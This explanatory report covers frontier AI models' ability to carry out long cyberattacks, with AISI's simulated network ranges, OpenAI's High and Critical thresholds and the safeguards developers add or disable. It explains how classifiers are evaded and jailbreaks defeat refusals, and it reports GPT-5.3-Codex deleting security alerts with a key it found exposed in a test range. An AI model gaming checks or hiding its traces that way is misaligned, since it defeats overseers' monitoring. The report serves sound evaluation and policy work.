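# Long, multi-step cyberattack capability in frontier AI models, and the safeguards developers add or remove

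## The basic terms: long cyber tasks and the safeguards around them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. They can write, run and correct software, which makes them useful both to people who protect computer systems and to people who break into them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked their hacking skill since 2023. In April 2026, AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier, but that one model could now carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks, work that would take a human professional days.

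A long-horizon cyber task is a hacking or security task that takes a skilled person hours or days and needs many dependent steps. Developers put safeguards around models that can finish such tasks, and they worry more about these models than about ones that are good at isolated hacking puzzles. Evaluators sometimes remove the safeguards to find out what a model could do without them.

### The stages of an intrusion

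Marlow Freight is an invented haulage firm with ninety staff, who each have a laptop. One server holds shared files, another holds the payroll records, and a few administrators can change the settings on every machine. An attacker wants the payroll records.

The attack starts with entry, when the attacker gains control of one laptop, say that of a clerk in the bookings office. The clerk's account opens only the bookings system and some shared folders, so the attacker tries to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator. The payroll server is a different machine, so the attacker also has to discover that it exists, work out which accounts can open it and get hold of one. Security specialists call moving between machines "lateral movement". After these steps, the attacker reaches the goal, which might be to copy the records out of the company or to lock the firm out of its own files.

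Specialists use a finer division. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, which splits an attack on a company into fourteen goals, from reconnaissance to impact. These correspond closely to the stages of an attack, according to IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework*, but a few, such as avoiding detection, occupy the attacker more or less throughout. Real intrusions also repeat stages. On each new machine at Marlow Freight, the attacker has to look around again and may need new privileges.

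### From a single puzzle to a chain

A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained puzzle that the solver completes by finding a hidden string. The puzzle might be a single faulty web page. The solver knows that there is a weakness and roughly where to look, and can tell at once when an attempt has worked. The attacker at Marlow Freight, by contrast, has to work out which of the ninety laptops is worth attacking.

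Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, separates three levels of difficulty in its *CyScenarioBench*: a single task, a path of several steps, and a whole campaign with more than one possible route. Irregular writes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. It keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training, but this also prevents outsiders from fully checking its findings.

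Part of the difficulty is planning. The attacker has to decide which stolen password to try on which machine, and when to stop searching one place and move on. Another part is memory, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and an attack that lasts many hours produces far more. The model may need a file name in the sixth hour that appeared in the first.

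A model's chance of completing a long attack depends on how often it makes errors and whether it can recover from them. Suppose an attack has thirty steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single failure ends the attempt, the model finishes about 21% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself thirty times). At 99% per step, it finishes about 74% of the time. If the model stays at 95% but can retry each failed step once, it finishes about 93% of the time. This calculation is simplified because it treats errors as independent, while a model that has misunderstood the network at step four may well repeat the mistake on its second try. Still, a modest gain in reliability, or in noticing errors, could turn a model that rarely completes an attack into one that usually does.

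Evaluators measure this capability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model tries to complete a whole attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) provides an open collection of them and reports that current models completed "a non-trivial fraction" of the tasks, including some that required establishing a foothold and then compromising an internal network.

Evaluators also use a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate, which assumed an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A lower required success rate or a larger token budget would give the same model a longer horizon.

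### What a harness adds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a network connection or run a program. A harness, which OpenAI calls a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools and runs it for repeated turns.

A harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. A more elaborate harness may also store notes, summarize earlier steps when the context window fills up, or run several copies of the model in parallel.

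A test score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and a poor harness can make a strong model look weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests for dangerous capabilities, commits it to testing with the best harnesses available at the time. OpenAI still treats any one-off result as a lower bound, since somebody may build a better harness later.

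### Why the same request can be lawful or criminal

Suppose someone asks a model to find a route from the booking clerk's laptop to the payroll server. A security firm that Marlow Freight has hired to test its defences would ask this, and so would a thief. The correct route is the same for both. The owner's permission separates a lawful test from a crime, but a model cannot verify it from the request, because a thief can claim to have a contract and paste in a convincing letter.

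A dual-use request is one whose answer helps both defenders and attackers. Much ordinary security work is dual-use. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for software developers, lists penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), vulnerability research, large-scale scanning and malware analysis among the activities that serve defence but can also cause harm.

Long attack chains are useful to defenders too. AISI describes a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One frontier model found the full attack path for less than £150 in tokens. A developer that blocked every multi-step attack would also have blocked this defensive work.

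Developers could try to leave hacking knowledge out of a model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, identified two problems with this in its 2025 report on safeguards. Removing all such material would severely damage legitimate security work, and users can put the missing knowledge back through a prompt or further training. Most safeguards therefore leave the ability in place and are meant to control its use.

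### Four places where safeguards act

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good refusals, or reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this changes the model's behaviour but not its underlying ability. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training, and a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the refusals, can bypass it. Too much refusal training makes the model decline legitimate requests too. For security research and testing, a developer may produce a reduced-refusal model, which declines fewer cyber requests.

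A classifier is a separate model that labels prompts, tool calls or outputs so that a system can block, reroute or record them. Some classifiers are language models given written instructions. Others are probes, which are much smaller, need much less computing power, and check the main model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. The developer decides separately how the system should respond to each label. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber skill. A more sensitive classifier catches more attackers but also interrupts more programmers who have done nothing wrong. To avoid detection, an attacker can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts.

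Some safeguards apply to the user. A developer can check customers' identities and close the accounts of those who break the rules. It can also offer vetted access, meaning less restricted cyber capability for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. These checks come closest to establishing whether the user has permission, but they can show that a user works for a real security firm without showing that Marlow Freight hired that firm.

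A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach. The developer can withhold passwords, restrict access to files and cut the network connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several nested barriers: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet.

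A model's production safeguards are the classifiers, account enforcement and other protections that surround it when customers use it. They mainly address misuse by people. OpenAI plans separately for a model that causes harm on its own. If a model takes an unauthorised step during a test in the developer's own laboratory, a sandbox might contain it, but an identity check would not help. OpenAI relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. However, since one of its tests led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it has warned against relying on sandboxing alone.

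### Blocking, observing and the test score

Some safeguards stop an action, while others only record it or raise an alarm. A model with only the second kind can score as well as an unmonitored one.

| Safeguard | Effect on a capability test |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Lowers the score whenever the model declines part of the task |
| Classifier that blocks | Lowers the score by interrupting the chain |
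| Classifier that reroutes | Lowers the score, because a weaker model does some of the work |
| Classifier or log that only records | None |
| Identity check | None once the tester has access, though it may decide which version the tester gets |
| Account ban | Ends the test |
| Sandbox and network limits | Lower the score only if the task needs something out of reach |

Monitoring can lead to blocking when someone acts on what it finds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors at OpenAI that are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Half an hour is little time for people to investigate, but a model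 that issues commands continuously can get some way through an attack in that time.

The table also shows why evaluators switch safeguards off. A model that fails to reach the payroll server in a test may lack the skill, but it may also have refused at the third step, or a classifier may have handed the job to a weaker model. The score is the same in each case, but the danger differs, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak (one prompting method that defeats a safeguard across many different harmful requests) gets something close to the unrestricted model. OpenAI calls it a "flawed approach" to re-run capability tests on the safeguarded model and treat the lower score as proof that the safeguards work. It measures capability on a version that almost never refuses, and assesses each safeguard separately, partly by having people try to break it.

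That reasoning justifies removing refusals and blocking classifiers for a test, but not monitoring that only raises an alarm, since removing it would save money without changing the score. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The sandbox is a harder case. An evaluator may want to loosen it so that the model can use realistic tools, but when the model has few refusals left, the sandbox is the main barrier between the test and other people's computers.

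### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer defines in advance and that triggers extra safeguards once a model reaches it. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the developer first assesses whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Setting the level in advance makes it harder to put off deciding what counts as dangerous until just before a product launch.

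A threshold describes something a model could do, such as take over the network of a firm like Marlow Freight without help. Test scores are only evidence of whether a model can do it. OpenAI sets indicative scores for its tests, and an internal advisory group then weighs the results together with everything else it knows. People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a developer may treat it as having done so as a precaution, before it is certain. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met Critical, the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds (the lower is High).

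OpenAI wrote those thresholds, judges its own models against them and can change them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching critical levels that were hypothetical when the framework was written. The 2025 version already lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

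## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks

AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI planted weaknesses in it and arranged them into a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and imitates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery such as pumps and valves.

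### Starting access, scoring and budgets

A model starts with access to the network. At Marlow Freight, the attacker would already be inside, and the test would cover only what came next. AISI also explicitly tells the model to attack, so the ranges measure its ability to do so but don't show whether it would choose to.

The score is the number of steps that the model completes, so a run that stalls two thirds of the way through scores about 21 instead of zero. AISI also marks nine milestones along the chain, which run from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests the model received feedback on whether it had completed the whole task, but not on partial progress, so it got no confirmation that gaining access to another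 machine had brought it closer to the goal.

AISI normally allows 100 million tokens per run. That total covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Since a harness typically shows the model the earlier transcript again at each turn, the same passage can count many times. A full run on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two Anthropic models, cost about $85, as AISI reported in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

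AISI and Irregular had already argued, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that evaluators need many tokens to see what recent models can do. AISI later reported in *More compute, more capability* that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the range.

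### Scores on the two ranges

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which reports AISI's early results, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

Progress also rose log-linearly with the token budget: each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with the larger budget, six more than with the smaller one. If its progress were exactly log-linear, doubling the budget would add slightly less than two steps, and the operator would have to spend more money but wouldn't need more skill.

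The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole range, so the last ten steps account for more than half the estimated time. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In AISI's ten runs, it took over the whole network three times and averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single run in the earlier paper. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned against reading this as weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections.

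OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones a few weeks later. Then, in May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version of the model saved during its development) had completed both ranges.

| Model tested | The Last Ones, complete runs | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, April report | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, April report | 2 of 10 | None |
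| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May report | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI published two scores for GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both give the 2 of 10 from the first announcement, while AISI's May update gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. AISI may have run the test again, or it may have tested a different version, since The Decoder's caption to the May chart refers to "GPT-5.5-Cyber". The difference means very little, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, at 95% confidence. The rise from three to six for Mythos Preview could also be partly luck, though the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

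The estimate of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert also rose, from 14 hours in the early paper to about 20 in AISI's reports since April. The range still has 32 steps, and the April report gives no reason for the revision. Both figures are estimates, not timings of someone who completed the range. The 6 hours given for the best early run should be compared with the 14-hour estimate, not the 20-hour one.

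AISI has also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, it found that GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, a model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored below the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely interfered with the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused one of AISI's separate, smaller hacking tasks, and the testers asked again.

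### Why a chain is harder than a set of puzzles

The Last Ones has 32 steps. If the steps were independent and a model had no second tries, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its runs. At 95% it would finish about 19%, and at 99% about 72%. Under these assumptions, a model that solves 90% of separate puzzles would rarely take over the whole network.

By the same calculation, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish three runs in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six in ten. Mythos Preview could therefore have doubled its completions by failing at 1.6% of steps instead of 3.7%, a difference few people would notice if they watched it do one step at a time.

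Actual runs do not follow this pattern closely. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs in April and averaged 22 steps over all ten, so its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18. If every step were equally likely to end a run, those unfinished runs would have averaged about 12. The model seems to have completed the early steps fairly dependably and then got stuck at a few hard ones.

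Retries also raise the odds of success, as they did in the thirty-step attack, and a long run allows many of them. AISI suggests that additional tokens help most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes. This is often possible in hacking, where a model can, for example, test a stolen password by trying to log in.

Alternative paths can also help an attacker. In a network with several routes to the payroll server, a failed step may delay the attack without ending it. Irregular builds its scenarios from attack trees, diagrams that show what each step requires and where an attacker can branch off. A model has fewer alternatives in The Last Ones because AISI arranged the network's weaknesses in sequence.

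None of this helps a model that keeps repeating the same mistake. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from its progress whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The distinction matters for forecasting because a better harness might fix a planning problem but probably would not supply a technique the model did not know.

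McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving with more tokens at the 100 million limit. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, with few steps left to complete.

### Time horizons and the pace of progress

Two ranges are too few to estimate a trend, so AISI measures the pace of progress on its "narrow suite", a larger set of separate hacking tasks. The tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and breaking into web applications.

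In May 2026, AISI explained how it estimates a model's time horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates of completion time for the rest. It then runs the model on all the tasks and uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate the time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

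In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Developers began releasing reasoning models then, which work through a problem at length before answering. The horizon grows a little less than threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

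Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not say precisely by how much, because its tasks were too easy for them. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit.

AISI keeps the token limit at 2.5 million so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without any limit, the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. But a low limit makes progress look slower. When AISI raised it to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models of the past year became about 60% steeper. The 14-hour estimate calls for some caution because the longest task in the May suite is only 12 hours.

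The trend steepens because longer tasks need more tokens. A model uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which only newer models can solve.

### The case that progress is on trend

One could accept all these scores and still doubt that anything unusual happened in April 2026, because Mythos Preview broke AISI's trend but barely changed a similar one from METR, a research non-profit. METR estimates time horizons for software engineering, a related but broader skill. AISI calculates that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

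The count of completed runs may also exaggerate the change. A model that reliably reached step 31 would score no completions, but with one more step it would count as able to take over a whole network. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, gave a different reason to be less impressed. He noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when its user provided more scaffolding. However, that comparison concerns finding software vulnerabilities, which is only part of an attack, and the extra scaffolding supplies some of the organisation that a range requires from the model.

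The average number of steps completed is a better test of the sceptic's case because it doesn't depend on whether a model finishes, which can exaggerate small gains. With 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose by about eight steps in the eighteen months to February 2026. With 100 million, it rose by six in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The token budgets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress sped up. AISI was more cautious in May, saying it was unclear whether the two new models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The answer matters less to defenders than it might seem, because the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year even on the older trend.

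### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and little defensive software, and a model loses no points for setting off alarms. In a real attack, each additional step gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, the attacker would be caught about 81% of the time, even with perfect technique.

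*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, makes the same objection more generally. RAND wants tests of attacking skill to include defenders who respond, as well as puzzles and static, vulnerable machines. AISI largely agrees. It concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

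The Last Ones starts the model inside the network, which is a real advantage because getting in can be the hardest part. This starting point is still plausible, since an attacker who finds access that someone else left behind begins in roughly the same position. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in breaking into a system.

### Zero Energy, a harder range

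AISI addressed some of these objections with Zero Energy, a range that took it five months to design, build and secure. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

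Most importantly, AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy. The model had to find one that the designers did not know about, rather than follow a designed path as in The Last Ones. It started with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and its goal was to gain administrative control of the research section.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. Twelve out of twelve is much stronger evidence than three out of ten, because a model with a true success rate of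 78% would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in twenty.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

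For these runs, AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and without internet access. Because the safeguards were disabled, the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. One standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

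AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models still had no credentials and had to defeat the internal protections, but Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, therefore did not test how a model would get in from outside.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a statement about the models' ability, since a larger budget, a better harness or a human guide might improve the results. But the models might do worse against a real company with a security team watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof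 that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models from one starting position outside the network and one inside it.

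## Why OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as a High cyber risk

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Stronger models soon followed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes the first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability, released in March, and Astra met the higher Critical threshold in September. The February decision is still a useful case because OpenAI explained it at length and did not claim to have proved that the model was High.

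Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to hit "high" for cybersecurity, as quoted in Goldman (2026), *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, was more careful. It said the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but was taking precautions because it could not rule this out.

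### Two routes to High

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, in either of two ways. The first is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. At Marlow Freight, such a model would get from the clerk's laptop to the payroll records without anyone directing it. The second is to automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, roughly those that would be useful in a real attack. Such a model would find an unknown flaw in the firm's file-sharing software and write a working attack for it, and a human thief could carry out the rest of the theft.

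Skilled labour often limits the number of attacks, because few people can carry out a difficult intrusion and each can work on only a few targets at a time. If a model did the work, the same gang could attack hundreds of firms like Marlow Freight. At the High level, OpenAI is mainly concerned that existing kinds of attack could become common enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

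Few individual hacks do that much damage. When OpenAI studied how a model might contribute to harm on this scale, it concluded that it should assess "operations or campaigns, rather than discrete actions". These campaigns last a long time, combine several capabilities, often use custom-built tools and adapt to what the attacker finds. OpenAI distinguishes them from phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. Thieves can already write phishing emails, so a model would help them more if it saved time and labour in planning an attack, carrying it out and keeping it going.

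OpenAI's assessment of High concentrates on more sophisticated attacks, which is a drawback because a model that ran thousands of simple ransomware attacks at once might do enormous damage without any long campaign. This would also increase the volume of existing attacks. OpenAI's usage rules do prohibit such attacks.

### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI examined past cyberattacks that caused severe harm by either route and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits (techniques or code that take advantage of a vulnerability), automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI does not name the attacks in the system card, so outsiders cannot check this finding. It then matched a test to each skill.

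| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scores it | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced exploits | Professional capture-the-flag tasks | At least one success in 12 attempts | Level with GPT-5.3-Codex | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench | Average success on a single attempt | 87% | 90% |
| End-to-end automation | Cyber range | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% of scenarios | 80% of scenarios |

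The capture-the-flag tasks are publicly available challenges that require at least two exploitation steps. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, without giving the model a description of the vulnerability or the application's source code. The range has 15 scenarios, each with an abstract goal.

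A model can pass the range without being reliable. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds only 5% of the time still has a 56% chance of passing. Allowing that many attempts is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can do something at all. A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry, though needing many attempts makes the attacker easier to detect. CVE-Bench is scored more strictly because it averages single attempts, but OpenAI's experts consider its vulnerabilities relatively straightforward.

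### How the results changed in two months

In December 2025, OpenAI decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not a High cyber risk. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that the model was not consistent enough, and that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", was incompatible with cyber operations at scale.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, the consistency test, only slightly above its predecessor's 87%. It still failed some attempts even though the challenges were straightforward. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three of 102 attempts. If both models had the same true success rate and the attempts were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time by chance. CVE-Bench alone is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had a capability its predecessor lacked.

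The cyber range is better evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. Part of this gap comes from four scenarios that OpenAI had added since December. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of them, while GPT-5.2-Codex and the still older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed none. On the 11 older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten, GPT-5.2-Codex eight and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine.

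The model's actions in individual scenarios are more persuasive than the percentages. In "Binary Exploitation", it had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how the program operated and use that knowledge to take over the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses the exploit needed. "Medium Command and Control" required the model to control a machine over an unreliable connection, which meant repeatedly testing which channels worked. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had seen do this reliably.

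OpenAI had originally intended to let models browse the web during "Firewall Evasion", which relies on a vulnerability from 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex found the vulnerability without browsing, by probing the service directly.

It failed three scenarios:

- "EDR Evasion" required it to learn a network's detection rules and avoid triggering them. (EDR, endpoint detection and response, is software that watches individual machines for attacks.)
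- "CA/DNS Hijacking" required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic in order to steal a key.
- "Leaked Token" required it to exploit insecure services, including a messaging service, and use the credentials it found to reach further information.

The model did complete EDR Evasion at first, but by an unintended route. After setting off too many alerts, it found a key that the test's logging system had exposed and used it to delete the alerts. Once OpenAI fixed this flaw, the model tried similar methods and failed.

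That failure matters because the first way to meet the High criterion involves reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI acknowledges that its scenarios do not yet represent such a target, with defences and monitoring that could disrupt an attack, and that they contain fewer distractions than a real network. AISI's early ranges had similar limits. GPT-5.3-Codex could complete many attacks on weakly defended networks, but it failed the scenario that most directly penalised detection.

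### Irregular's results

OpenAI also had Irregular test a near-final version of the model. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and ran each challenge several times. It compared the results with those of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general-purpose model of the same generation.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 68% | 86% |
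| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evasion | 53% | 52% | 53% |

These figures do not show the clear improvement that OpenAI saw on its own range. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at network attacks, but GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and the older models in its own harness. Differences in set-up can change such scores a lot. In December, for example, OpenAI reported 79% for GPT-5.2-Codex on network attacks, 11 points above the later figure, on a selection of only medium and hard challenges.

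GPT-5.3-Codex, like GPT-5.2-Codex before it, solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. This is the strongest evidence against classing the model as High by the first route. But a score of zero doesn't show how close the model came, and it is weaker evidence against a High rating by the second route, which requires the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities but not to run a whole campaign.

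### Ruling High out

OpenAI rules out High for any model that misses the required score on any of its three tests. A model that reaches all three scores might be High, but it might also fail against a real, defended network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the safeguards for that level.

The first half of this reasoning is open to doubt, because OpenAI's definition gives two alternative routes to High while its tests require all three skills. A model that could find and exploit new vulnerabilities but not complete a whole attack might meet the definition by the second route, yet it would fail the range and OpenAI would not class it as High. OpenAI justifies requiring all three skills by saying that past attacks by either route needed them. But human attackers could supply the planning and consistency themselves and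 use the model only for the exploits. The tests may therefore miss a model that removes one bottleneck for people who can already do the rest.

The decision to act without proof is easier to defend. Suppose that needless safeguards would cost legitimate users $50 million in lost work, and that releasing a High model without them would cause $5 billion in expected damage. If the safeguards prevented all of the damage, they would be worth having whenever the chance that the model was High exceeded 1%, or 2% if they prevented only half. The real amounts are unknown, but the gap between them is probably large. Waiting for proof would also be difficult when the tests do not include a hardened target, because the proof might come from an actual attack.

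A sceptic could reply that the restrictions burden people who have done nothing wrong. Goldman reports that OpenAI delayed full access to GPT-5.3-Codex through its API, the interface that lets developers build the model into their own software and run it at scale. OpenAI also restricted high-risk security uses. It took these steps even though the model had solved none of Irregular's full scenarios.

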